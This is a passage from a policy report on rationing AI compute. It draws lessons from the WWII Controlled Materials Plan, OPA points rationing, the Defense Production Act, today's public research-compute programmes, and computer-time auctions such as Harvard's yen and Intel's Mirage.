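Manufacturers that sold goods in small amounts to many customers applied directly to the Board, because tracing each sale back to an agency would have taken too long. Breaking the rules was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

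An allotment number was a claim on a stated tonnage in a stated month, so it could not inflate as a priority rating could. Once the committee had approved a programme, that programme's orders for the three metals ranked equally with everyone else's. An agency that wanted more steel for one project had to take it from another of its own, and it knew far better than the Board which project could spare it.

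Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, judges that the plan controlled what was built and when well, but that it took many thousands of people and a great deal of time to run. The Board had to make separate allotments for 13 categories of carbon steel and 10 of alloy steel.

Components were also a bottleneck. There might be enough steel for all the ships due in a quarter but too few valves or motors, and components were still distributed under the old ratings. In February 1943 the Board began approving delivery schedules for critical components. Buyers needed its permission to order the scarcest ones, and the Board could name the plant that would fill the order. A scheme that allotted accelerators but ignored memory, networking and power could run into the same problem.

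### What the agencies asked for

Landon-Lane and Rockoff took figures for the second half of 1943 from the Board's own reports. Requests survive only for the fourth quarter.

| Metal, fourth quarter of 1943 | Agencies requested | Estimated supply | Board allotted to agencies | Agencies passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.599 | 15.376 | 16.699 | 15.890 |
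| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.944 | 2.409 | 2.607 | 2.417 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for more of every metal than the mills could supply. For carbon steel, requests exceeded supply by 27.5%, and the Board allotted about 85% of the amount requested. (The paper's text gives a slightly higher allotment than its table, 16.898 million tons.) Some of the excess came from programmes that really were too large, which the plan existed to cut back. But an agency that expected a cut also had good reason to ask for more than it needed.

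The last column suggests that many did. The agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, received 16.7 million, and passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors. Officials called this "allotment attrition". It seems to have continued down the chain, with contractors ordering less than their allotments and mills shipping less than was ordered. Some of the attrition had causes other than exaggeration. Agencies sometimes cancelled projects after receiving their metal, held back emergency reserves, or found metal elsewhere.

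For four of the five metals, the Board promised more than it expected the mills to produce. Its reports suggest it wanted to keep the mills under pressure. Some allotments then went unused, which brought the amount claimed close to supply. An authority could overpromise chip-hours in the same way, but it would first have to watch several rounds to learn how many allotments go unused.

### Did the plan win the production war?

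For decades, most historians thought the Controlled Materials Plan had worked. In 1951 the journalist Eliot Janeway credited it with the rise in munitions output from just over $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. An official Army history compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Rockoff himself once shared the view that it had succeeded.

He and Landon-Lane revised the story after examining the monthly figures. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell. War output rose only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943, according to an alternative estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets.

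Landon-Lane and Rockoff also looked for dates when output growth changed. Total munitions production sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition was the only category that sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan had started.

The authors think it unlikely that manufacturers began preparing for the plan as soon as they heard of it in November 1942, because the Board had little credibility by then and firms that expected strict rationing in eight months had more reason to hoard than to economise.

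The plan could still have helped factories use metal and labour better. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used a lot of carbon steel, output per hour of work rose about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak. The plan could have contributed at most that 12%, and much of the gain came from building the same ship many times. Aircraft production is even weaker evidence for the plan. The office that allotted some of the aluminium for aircraft overstated its needs and at first did not make its manufacturers cut production to match what it received. Its accounts balanced only after two quarters, when aircraft output was two months from its peak.

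The evidence rules out the old claim that the plan doubled production, but not a modest benefit. A regression that controlled for falling unemployment found a positive effect in every category except aircraft, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The record also doesn't show how well the plan would have worked in a severe shortage, because metal supplies were nearly sufficient by the time it took effect.

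The two economists also dispute that the plan was a triumph of central control. They call it a retreat from detailed planning, because it covered only three metals and left most decisions to agencies and contractors. Its predecessor, the Production Requirements Plan, had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and had tried to set quantities for individual plants. The economists' description seems right, although the retreat also shifted power. The historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman cites, thought the plan strengthened the hold of the military and the largest companies over the economy.

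Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the real cause of the boom was that the government paid well for munitions and financed the factories, which drew in businesses and workers as gold had drawn people to California in 1849. The aluminium company Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 after the government offered it profitable contracts with little risk. Output rose after a delay because factories took time to build. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right, a government facing a physical shortage of chips should expect allotments to change who gets the chips, and should look to investment to increase the supply.

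The timing also matters for anyone copying the plan, because eight months passed between when it was announced and when it became compulsory. Eberstadt's surviving papers on the plan are almost entirely about finding staff.

### Laboratories as claimants

The wartime plan translates fairly easily into an organisation chart for compute.

| Role | In 1943 | In a scheme for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the allotments | War Production Board | A national compute board |
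| States needs and divides its share | Army, Navy and other agencies | Each large laboratory, the defence ministry, and a public body applying for universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses |
| Uses the allotment | Contractors and subcontractors | Research and product teams, and outside firms that work for them |
| Honours the numbers and reports deliveries | Metal mills | Cloud companies and the laboratories' own data centres |

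If data centres played the role that the mills did, the scheme would cover rented chips, whereas a rule on Nvidia's sales would miss every chip already running.

The second row includes a public body because small users have nobody else to speak for them. *Defensive War* reports that even during the war, each member of the Requirements Committee tried to keep the others' shares small, and that railways and workers' housing sometimes lost out to military claims that were no better. Laboratories would have even more reason to argue down one another's allotments, because they are rivals, whereas the committee's members worked for one government and wanted to win the same war. Laboratories with seats on the committee would also see their competitors' plans. The board would do better to take requests in confidence and have its own staff examine them.

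Those staff would have many inflated and premature requests to look for. The Board's reviewers found supply officers who overestimated the steel in a tank, asked for too many spare parts, and set completion dates long before anyone needed the product. Some were rushing in 1942 to finish equipment that would have sat in storage for two years. One group of shipyards held steel it could not use for 18 months, while builders of escort vessels urgently needed it.

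A laboratory can inflate a request just as easily. The training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example takes about 62.5 million H100-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the laboratory assumes 3 × 10^14 instead, the estimate rises to 83 million. Adding 20% for failed runs brings the request to 100 million, 60% more than the first figure, though neither assumption looks unreasonable.

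The board could check some of this.

- **Efficiency.** The laboratory's records show how fast its chips ran in earlier training runs and how many runs failed. The board can ask why the next run should go worse.
- **Readiness.** The board can check the date of a new site's grid connection and withhold the allotment until then. A similar check would have caught the shipyards' steel.
- **Existing capacity.** Scheduler logs show which chips are busy but not whether the jobs are empty, and a low rate of arithmetic may only mean that the chips are decoding. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of the jobs themselves.
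- **Past use.** A laboratory that repeatedly leaves part of its allotment unused has probably been asking for too much. If the board cuts its next allotment automatically, though, the laboratory will run pointless jobs to use up the hours. Letting it return hours early without a penalty would reduce that temptation.

These tests work best for a training run that engineers have already designed, and badly for research. A tank's design fixes the amount of steel in it, but no design fixes how many experiments a laboratory should run before it trains its next model, or how many tokens that model needs. The laboratory can always propose another experiment, and the experiment will usually be useful.

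The tests also show only whether a request fits a plan, not whether the plan deserves the compute. In the war, the President and the military chiefs decided how many ships and aircraft the country needed, and the Board calculated how many tons of metal those would take. A compute board would have to decide how much a better coding assistant matters compared with a model for drug discovery. If it can't, it will probably allocate compute by past use, which favours the laboratories that already have the most, or by political influence.

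### The Defense Production Act

The United States kept a version of the wartime power in the Defense Production Act of 1950. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Dodge explains how a president could use it to obtain GPUs. Title I of the Act lets the President allocate materials and require companies to put contracts that promote national defence ahead of all others. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and the government used Title I in 2022 during a shortage of baby formula.

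Dodge wants the government to move to the front of the queue for GPUs and build a public cloud for research and other public purposes. Title III of the Act would allow it to buy the chips. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but the President can waive this requirement in a national emergency or by determining that a shortfall would severely impair defence, and presidents often do. The money could come from a special fund, which received $588 million from Congress in fiscal year 2024. Dodge expects that amount to be enough for thousands of H100s or similar chips.

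The purchase is small next to the largest laboratories' contracts, so it would disturb the market little. Dodge accepts that it could still displace important private users while chips are scarce. The government's priority would also apply only to factories it can command. It could make Nvidia serve one customer first, but it has no such power over TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

A public cloud would need only a few rated orders, and ratings work well when they are rare. Problems would arise if laboratories with defence contracts also asked for ratings, because Dodge's argument that GPUs are essential to national defence would support their requests equally well. A future administration that granted every such request would repeat the ratings inflation of 1941. To divide most of the country's frontier compute, it would need to use the Act's power to allocate quantities from a known total, with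 allotments that expire.

The legal position also needs checking before anyone relies on it, because Dodge describes the Act as of September 2024, and the Act's main powers were due to lapse at the end of September 2025 unless Congress renewed them.

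## Rationing by points: the wartime food record

By August 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan was dividing metal among fourteen agencies. But canned food and meat had about 130 million claimants, too many for officials to examine each request, so the US government gave each person a budget of points and let them choose how to spend it. Research groups that share a public computer are in a similar position, because they are numerous, want different things and know their own needs best.

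The Office of Price Administration (OPA) controlled consumer prices and ran the rationing. National income rose from about $71 billion in 1939 to almost $161 billion in 1944 while many goods grew scarcer, so at controlled prices people wanted to buy far more than the shops had. The agency argued in its own short history, *Rationing in World War II* (Office of Price Administration, 1946), that without rationing, goods would have stayed near where they were made and gone to people with the most money and the most time to shop.

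### Four methods for different goods

| Method | What each buyer received | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coupons | The same quantity of one good as everyone else | Sugar, coffee, shoes |
| Points | An equal budget to spend across a group of goods | Canned and other processed foods; meat, fats, cheese, canned fish and canned milk |
| Differential coupons | A quantity of one good that varied with need, on application | Gasoline, fuel oil |
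| Certificates | Permission to buy a single item, after proving need | Tyres, cars, typewriters, bicycles, rubber footwear, stoves |

Uniform coupons suit a good that most people use in similar amounts. They would have worked badly for canned food, because tastes differed between regions and supplies changed with the seasons. OPA's staff handbook, *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), limits equal shares to milder shortages. When a good had almost run out, OPA gave the whole supply to selected groups, such as doctors, firefighters and war workers.

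Gasoline rationing combined the two approaches. Every registered car got a basic ration, and people who had to drive for work could apply for more. Gasoline was scarce only in the eastern states, but OPA rationed it elsewhere too to save tyres, because Japan had cut off 97% of the country's crude rubber. A compute authority that is short of one component could likewise ration something easier to meter, such as electricity.

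### Spending points

OPA froze sales of canned food in February 1943 while schools handed out a new ration book. Instructions in the *Anaheim Gazette* (1943), a Californian newspaper, explain the rules. Each person, babies included, had 48 blue points for the first month, in stamps worth 8, 5, 2 and 1. Families had to declare the cans they already owned, and officials tore out stamps for any cans above an allowance, though never more than half of a month's ration at once. Red stamps for meat, fats and cheese followed on 29 March, at 16 points a week.

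Shoppers paid in both money and points. An item's point value was the same in every shop and did not depend on its price or quality. In March 1943 a market advertising in the *Anaheim Gazette* sold a large can of tomatoes for 10 cents and 24 points, and a can of peaches the same size for 21 cents and 21 points. A family's choice between them would depend on whether it was shorter of money or of points.

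Medium cans of peas, tomatoes and corn took 46 of the 48 points in the budget. *Rationing of Canned Foods*, a newspaper report from February 1943, explains that the budget was tight because civilians could have 13 million cases of canned fruit and vegetables a month, compared with 30 million in 1941–42.

*Point Values for Meats and Fats Given by OPA*, a Utah newspaper report, works through a purchase using the first official meat table. Chuck roast required 6 points a pound. For a roast of 3 pounds 10 ounces, the butcher charged 18 points for the three pounds and 3.75 for the ten ounces, which he rounded to 4. The total, 22 points, exceeded one person's weekly budget. A family of four had 64 points a week and could spend the remaining 42 on two pounds each of butter, cheese and hamburger.

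Point values for other cuts varied widely, according to the list in *Explanation Given On Point Values Of Foods Rationed Monday*. The same weight of porterhouse steak would have taken 29 points, and short ribs 15. Fresh pigs' feet took only 1 point a pound. OPA also had to define hamburger. Butchers could not collect more than 5 points a pound for ready-ground beef, so anyone who wanted ground round steak had to buy it whole, at 8 points, and have it ground to order. The rule presumably stopped butchers from passing off trimmings as steak and collecting the extra points. A cloud company that sells tokens instead of chip-hours creates a similar problem, because the customer can't see which chip produced the tokens.

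At first grocers could not give change for stamps, so shoppers had to save their low-value ones. In 1944 OPA made every food stamp worth ten points and gave grocers fibre tokens to use as change.

### Changing the values

Officials raised the point value of a food when too many people wanted it and lowered the value when stocks built up. They issued 21 numbered tables between March 1943 and December 1944, about one a month, according to the library record of the *Official table of point values for processed foods* (Office of Price Administration, 1943).

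OPA gave raisins and prunes high point values because they were scarce, and shoppers left them on the shelves. It cut both to 12 points a pound in March, then removed all dried fruit from rationing on the 29th to keep it from spoiling, as *Dried Fruits Removed From Ration Listings* reported. In May it freed dried soups for the same reason, after the month's charts had already been printed (*Rationing Setup Changed May 1*). A scarce good can go unsold if its point value is too high, so officials had to watch sales as well as supplies.

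Later changes in point values mostly followed supply. In July, when OPA expected the smallest civilian beef supply since rationing began, it raised beef by one point a pound and canned fish by four points, to 12. It also changed the values of 17 processed foods, raising 12 of them, according to *Changes Are Made In Point Values*. Point values steered shoppers as prices do, but a high value brought a cannery no extra money and so gave it no reason to produce more.

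Expiry dates also caused problems. The March stamps expired on the 31st, and the April stamps became valid on 25 March, so shoppers could use either for a week. The Office of War Information's *Victory* (1943) warned families that 48 points had to last 31 days and that anyone who budgeted for four weeks would run out three days early.

By spring 1944 OPA had cancelled the expiry dates on red and blue stamps. Its *OPA Food Guide for Retailers* (1944) also announced sugar stamps with no set expiry date, to relieve the rush at the end of each period. OPA still issued 30 red points every two weeks and 50 blue points a month. *Many Changes in Point Values*, apparently from early 1945, lists expiry dates again, staggered over several months. Stamps without expiry dates let a household save for a large purchase, but if many households save, they can later try to buy more food than the shops have.

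### Getting the stamps back

Grocers would have had little reason to collect stamps if they could restock without them. OPA therefore required retailers to give their stamps to wholesalers in exchange for new supplies, and wholesalers to give them to manufacturers, who surrendered them to OPA. OPA called this "flowback". Companies in the metals supply chain had to pass allotment numbers up to their suppliers in much the same way. When meat rationing began, retailers collected stamps for almost two weeks before they had to surrender any, so that they could build up a working stock of points.

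Large shops soon had too many stamps to count. From January 1943 they could deposit the stamps in a ration account at an ordinary bank and give suppliers ration cheques for points or pounds of food. Bank tellers checked the deposits, so the local boards did not have to count the stamps, but OPA later needed special centres to look for counterfeits.

Restaurants had their own allotments, based on how many people they had served in December 1942. They received up to 0.6 points of processed food for each person, compared with about 0.52 for each meal at home (48 points over 93 meals). People who ate out could therefore save their own stamps. Similarly, researchers could stretch their compute budgets by sending work to a commercial AI service with its own allotment.

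OPA borrowed ration banking from Britain, which had started its points scheme in December 1941, fifteen months before the American one. Britain kept staples such as butter and sugar on fixed rations and used points for a changing list of other foods, including lentils and tapioca. The Ministry of Food explained in a public notice, *Changes in Point Values*, that overseas supplies varied and demand shifted, especially for unfamiliar foods. The United States ended points rationing in November 1945. Britain was still fixing point values for four weeks at a time in 1949–50, according to an official guide reproduced in The 1940s Experiment's *Rationing in the UK* (2022).

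On 30 June 1945 the American rationing programmes had more than 100,000 volunteers, about 27,000 paid employees and more than 5,600 local boards. The staff amounted to roughly one person for every thousand residents, although they handled gasoline, shoes and other goods as well as food. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?*, a study of India's government ration shops, suggests how much such administrative costs matter. It estimates that the shops do better than a universal transfer for three of the four goods they sell, but that the gains disappear if corruption or administration takes more than 6% of the money.

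For compute, software could do most of what the volunteers did. A scheduler can deduct points when a job starts, and it has far fewer users to serve. People would still have to set the budgets and point values.

### When equal shares beat prices

Equal budgets give nothing extra to people with unusually great need. Prices give more to people who will pay more, but those people may just be richer. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977), Martin Weitzman works out which method is better at getting a good to those who need it most. He considers goods such as basic food, education and medical care, which a society may want to distribute fairly as an end in itself.

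In his model, a person faced with a price *p* buys

*x* = *A* − *B*λ*p* + ε

- ε is how far the person's need is above or below the average, so its own average is zero.
- λ is how much an extra dollar matters to the person. It is high for the poor and low for the rich, with an average of one.
- *A* and *B* are the same for everyone.

Ideally, each person would get an equal share plus ε. Equal rations leave out ε, so their average squared error is its variance, V(ε). At the clearing price *p̂*, purchases do reflect need, but they also reflect income, and the average squared error is *B*²*p̂*²V(λ). The advantage of prices over equal rations is therefore

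δ = V(ε) − *B*²*p̂*²V(λ)

Prices do better than equal rations when needs vary widely and incomes are similar, and worse when the reverse is true. A higher clearing price strengthens the case for equal rations.

Suppose four equally common types of research group share a computer that can supply an average of 100 chip-hours to each.

| Type of group | Ideal share | Bought at the clearing price | Equal ration |
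|---|---|---|---|
| High need, well funded | 140 | 170 | 100 |
| High need, poorly funded | 140 | 110 | 100 |
| Low need, well funded | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Low need, poorly funded | 60 | 30 | 100 |

Prices leave every group 30 hours from its ideal, and equal rations leave every group 40 hours away. The squared errors are 900 and 1,600, so prices do better. If funding moved purchases by 50 hours instead of 30, the squared error under prices would rise to 2,500 and equal rations would do better.

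An authority can't observe need directly, but it can apply Weitzman's test to purchases. If the variance in purchases among users with similar incomes is more than half the variance among all users, prices do better than rations. In the table, the two variances are 1,600 and 2,500, so prices do better. The test assumes that need and income are unrelated. If well-funded groups also run the larger projects, the test underestimates how much needs vary and is therefore biased towards rations.

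Research groups' grants differ enormously, which favours rations, but so do their needs. One group may want ten chip-hours to test a small model, and another may want 100,000 to train a model. The authority can sort projects into size classes and give equal budgets to all projects in a class, but officials will have to decide which class each project belongs in, and needs will still vary within each class.

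Under the model, prices are mostly the better way to allocate chips among firms. Firms' needs vary at least as much, and a firm with a profitable use for chips can often raise the money to rent them, so its bid depends less on how rich it is. Start-ups that can't get finance are an exception. One weakness of the model is that it counts whatever a buyer purchases at a given income as a sign of need, so a laboratory that bought chips to keep them from a rival would appear to need them badly.

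The model also leaves out the money that prices raise, and Weitzman warns that how that money is spent may matter more than anything else in the comparison. He also discusses letting people sell their rations. Both sides gain from a voluntary sale, but the good may still not reach those who need it most. Sah's *Queues Rations and Market Comparisons* (1987) ranks resaleable rations as best for the poor, followed by rations without resale, queues and the market.

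According to Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, James Tobin, an economist who had surveyed the theory of rationing in 1952, wanted the government to give poor people cash and leave prices alone, but to distribute certain essentials equally outside the market. Weitzman credits Tobin's 1970 essay with stressing that the choice between rations and prices also depends on whether supply can grow. The case for rations applies well to a public computer of fixed size, but less well to the wider chip market, where high prices help to pay for new factories.

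### Points for chip time

Suppose a public cloud has 100 H100s and 50 B200s, and 152 research groups with similar projects each receive 12,000 points every four weeks. Officials set one point value for the 240 weekday daytime hours in that period and another for the remaining 432.

| Chip and time slot | Chip-hours available | First value, points per chip-hour | Chip-hours requested | Next value |
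|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, weekday daytime | 24,000 | 20 | 24,000 | 20 |
| H100, nights and weekends | 43,200 | 10 | 31,200 | 7 |
| B200, weekday daytime | 12,000 | 40 | 15,000 | 50 |
| B200, nights and weekends | 21,600 | 20 | 21,600 | 20 |

At the first values, the whole stock costs 1,824,000 points, exactly the number issued. The groups try to spend them all, but they request 3,000 more daytime B200 hours than exist and leave 12,000 H100 hours idle. Officials therefore raise the daytime B200 value and lower the H100 value. The stock now costs 1,814,400 points, so the groups still have enough points for all of it. If officials had only raised the B200 value, the stock would have cost 1,944,000 points, more than the groups had, and some chips would have stayed idle. If the new values are still wrong, officials adjust them again after the next round of requests.

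With this method, each group can work out how many H100s a B200 is worth for its own job, so officials don't have to decide this for them. A group limited by memory speed may reach a different answer from one limited by arithmetic speed. Officials still need separate values for large blocks of linked chips, because 64 chips for one hour are much more useful for training than one chip for 64 hours.

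Changing point values monthly, as in wartime, would let groups plan their experiments. Officials would also have to revise the values when new chips arrived, when better software made an old chip more useful, or when a conference deadline approached. But a chip-hour can't be stored as food can, and it is lost if nobody has booked it by the time it starts. The scheduler could automatically cut the point value of unbooked hours a day ahead, then give away whatever remained. To discourage groups from waiting for the discount, it could restrict discounted hours to jobs that it may interrupt.

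A training run that needed 60,000 points would use five periods of a group's budget. The group could never run it if points expired every four weeks. But if points never expired, many groups might save them and try to use the compute at the same time. OPA faced a similar problem in 1944 with retailers who wanted to store pork in freezers. It lent them points that they had to spend by 30 April or return. A compute authority could lend points in the same way for an agreed slot, and use certificates for the few runs too large for any normal budget.

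Groups would also have a reason to manipulate the count used to set their budgets. OPA gave every baby a full budget, but a family could not legally claim a baby it didn't have. A professor, however, can split one research group into three, or add names if the budget depends on headcount. The authority could set budgets by department instead, but the departments would then have to settle how to divide them.

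Flowback would work less well for chips than for food. A grocer who sold canned peas without collecting stamps soon had no stamps to restock with, but a cloud company could sell chip time outside the scheme for years before it needed to replace the chip. The authority would therefore have to compare the points the company collected each month with the hours its chips had run.

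## Sharing public computers among researchers

Wartime officials gave every family the same points because they did not want to judge what anyone cooked. The bodies that run public AI computers, by contrast, score proposals and award hours to the best. A few computer centres have instead given users budgets, as in points rationing, but let them set the prices by bidding for time in a currency that buys nothing else.

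### How four programmes choose projects

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). It pools government machines with cloud credits, chips and model access from companies. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers read it in a roughly monthly round. They check that the project fits the programme's focus areas, is ready to start, is technically feasible, needs NAIRR's resources, has a suitable team and justifies the hours requested. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches the chosen projects to machines, and may grant a different amount from the one requested.

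NAIRR provides no money for the research itself, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell applicants to have funding already. NAIRR's supply of computing also depends on donors. By January 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused the cloud services they were contributing.

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. That is an approval rate of about 58%, but some requests may still have been under review, and an approved project can receive fewer hours than its researchers wanted. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, which gave no matching count of requests. NSF was then setting up a permanent operations centre, at a cost of $35 million according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

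The US Energy Department's INCITE programme serves much larger projects. It awards 60% of the available time on the supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and researchers anywhere in the world can apply. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing facility, explains that panels of scientists from each discipline review the proposals over four months while the facilities check whether the software is ready. For 2026, applicants requested more than 141 million node-hours (a node is one server, usually with several accelerators) in 143 proposals, and 75 projects (52%) won time. OLCF does not say how many node-hours it awarded in total.

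INCITE invites proposals once a year. In April 2026 OLCF was already inviting them for calendar year 2027, so a researcher who thinks of an experiment just after the deadline can wait well over a year to run it.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has several application routes, which differ mainly in how much computing time they grant. The Gateway route gives each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run between four and five GPUs continuously. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff reads each application and looks for a new use of AI, a clear benefit and a link to government priorities. Every two weeks, staff sort the applications into three tiers. They fund the top tier first, favouring people who have never used AIRR, and draw lots if there aren't enough hours. If any hours remain, they draw lots in the middle tier.

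For the largest awards, applicants review one another. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer. That is about 17% of what the machine's 5,448 chips could supply in a year, and enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Each applicant had to score up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application. The organisers split reviewers and proposals into pools, each with its own budget, so that nobody could improve their chances by marking a rival down. Assessors considered scientific ambition, fit with the priority fields, responsible research, and past use of GPUs.

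In February 2026, a minister cited more than 350 AIRR projects in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has not given a count of rejected applications alongside that figure, though it has published an outside evaluation of the programme's early phase. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the government plans to expand AIRR to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

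The EU's AI Factories are centres built around the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries. Under the access terms EuroHPC introduced in 2025, start-ups and small firms can use the machines free of charge for research and innovation. Small requests are approved in order of arrival after basic checks. Outside experts assess large requests for excellence, impact and the quality of the plan.

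| Route | Size of request | Who judges it | Published timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up project | One resource, for up to three months | Reviewers, from an online form | Review within two weeks |
| NAIRR research project | No fixed maximum | At least two reviewers, then a matching committee | Decision within three months, then one to three weeks of setting up |
| INCITE | Very large | Panels by discipline, and the computing facilities | Four months of review, once a year |
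| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | One member of staff | About a month from application to access |
| AIRR open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Other applicants | 38 days from the closing date to the earliest start |
| EuroHPC Playground | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours | Staff, first come, first served | Two working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Staff, first come, first served | Four working days |
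| EuroHPC Large Scale | Above 50,000 GPU-hours | Outside experts | Ten working days from a cut-off date |

These are targets, and actual waits may be longer. All the programmes that publish a quick route review small requests lightly and large ones much more thoroughly. This approach limits the damage from a wrong decision, since a Gateway award has less than 1% as many hours as the largest open-access award.

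### From an award to a running job

Many award holders don't use their hours when they said they would. NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre separate from INCITE, published figures for 2024 in *Allocation Reductions*.

| Date in 2024 | Projects on pace to use at least 90% of their award by year's end | Projects that had already used 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% |
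| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% |

By October, nearly a quarter of the projects had almost run out of hours, while most others were behind in using theirs. NERSC therefore takes hours back during the year, based on the quarterly use each project forecast in its proposal. The hours return to a reserve, and programme managers give them to other projects. New projects are exempt for 60 days, and a project that loses hours can ask for more later.

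AIRR tries to avoid the problem by giving out less at the start. A Gateway user who has used over 90% of the award can ask for another 50%. On the larger Innovator route, UKRI releases the full award only after a team has shown that its work runs properly, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Credits on DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, expire every quarter. DiRAC also reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allotment and large ones that use less than 80%, according to *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how time is allocated on British research computers (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026).

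All these rules count the hours a job reserves, even when the chips sit idle, and every operator Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed complained about this. Measuring use directly would help, as would requiring people to book time. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average GPU utilisation on that platform, a shared American cluster of more than 1,400 GPUs, rose from 21.49% to 31.37% after managers introduced reservations for the sought-after A100 chips. Demand for high-end chips was growing at the time, so reservations may not explain the whole increase.

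Once researchers have an award, scheduling software decides when their jobs run, usually by scoring each waiting job on how long it has waited, how much its owner has used lately, its size and its priority class. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated different weights for these factors on a crowded machine. Weights tuned for a single goal kept the processors 91% to 92% busy, but the average job took more than 60 times as long from submission to completion as it needed to run. When they tuned the weights for several goals at once, the setting that kept the processors busiest, at 87.4%, cut that to 13.3 times. Another cut it to 8.2 times and still kept the processors 86.5% busy. The workload was artificial because no British centre could release its records in time, but an operator could run the same test on its own machine.

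However those weights are set, they don't reflect how urgent each job is. One group may have a paper due on Friday while another would be happy to wait a month. Researchers know how urgent their own jobs are, and an auction is one way to get them to reveal it.

### Harvard's yen

Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, described an early auction for computer time in *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968). Users of the university's PDP-1 wrote bids for future hours on a public chart, in a currency called yen, and a higher bid displaced a lower one. Harvard gave more yen to the projects it considered more important, so they could outbid other projects with equally urgent jobs.

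A user's bids could not total more yen than the user had. The yen used to book an hour became available again once that hour had passed. Someone with six yen could hold two hours at three yen each or six hours at one yen each, and bid again as the hours went by. Under monthly allotments, users tend to save time for emergencies and rush to use it at the end of the month. Sutherland reported that the yen system avoided this. His evidence is the experience of one small group sharing one machine, where colleagues could see each other's bids.

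### Mirage and the bidders who learned its rules

Users of Mirage, a later auction system, worked hard to game it. Mirage allocated time on a testbed of 148 wireless sensors at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. For example, a researcher could bid for any 32 sensors for eight hours at some point in the next three days. Software regularly chose a set of bids that could all be met and had a high total value.

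*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) studied four months of bidding for time on shared sensors. Eleven research projects received 312,148 node-hours, about 70% of the hours the sensors could supply. Bids for an hour on one sensor differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Some of that spread reflects bidding tactics, but the spread still suggests that a queue that treats all jobs alike ignores large differences in urgency.

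The users exploited the auction in several ways.

- At first they could see one another's bids, and winners paid what they had bid. When few people were bidding, users offered far less than the time was worth to them. Suppose a project values a slot at 500 units of currency but sees no competitor and bids 20. A late bidder who values it at only 40 can take it for 30. Mirage's operators responded by hiding the bids.
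- Users then found the lowest winning price by bidding low and raising the offer after each failure.
- One user split a large request into several bids and put a high price on only one. Once that bid had won some of the sensors, rivals who needed nearly the whole testbed no longer fitted, and the user's cheap bids picked up the rest.

Mirage took the currency that winning bidders paid and shared it among the projects, so a group that avoided busy periods gained purchasing power. It also taxed savings, which shrank large unspent balances over time and kept any group from saving indefinitely and then taking over the testbed.

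Hiding the bids doesn't prevent the other two tactics. Ng and colleagues proposed moving towards a pricing rule that gives users little reason to misstate what the time is worth to them. With one slot, a well-known rule does this by charging the highest bidder the second-highest bid, so users' bids affect whether they win but not how much they pay if they do. When auctions repeat and users want combinations of machines, the rule becomes hard to compute, and someone may still gain by waiting for the next round. The researchers therefore aimed for a rule that would only approximately reward honesty.

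### Google's internal market

Some of Google's computing clusters were crowded and others had room, but engineers had little reason to move their long-term services to the emptier ones. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental auction in which internal teams bid for long-term rights to bundles of processors, memory and disk space.

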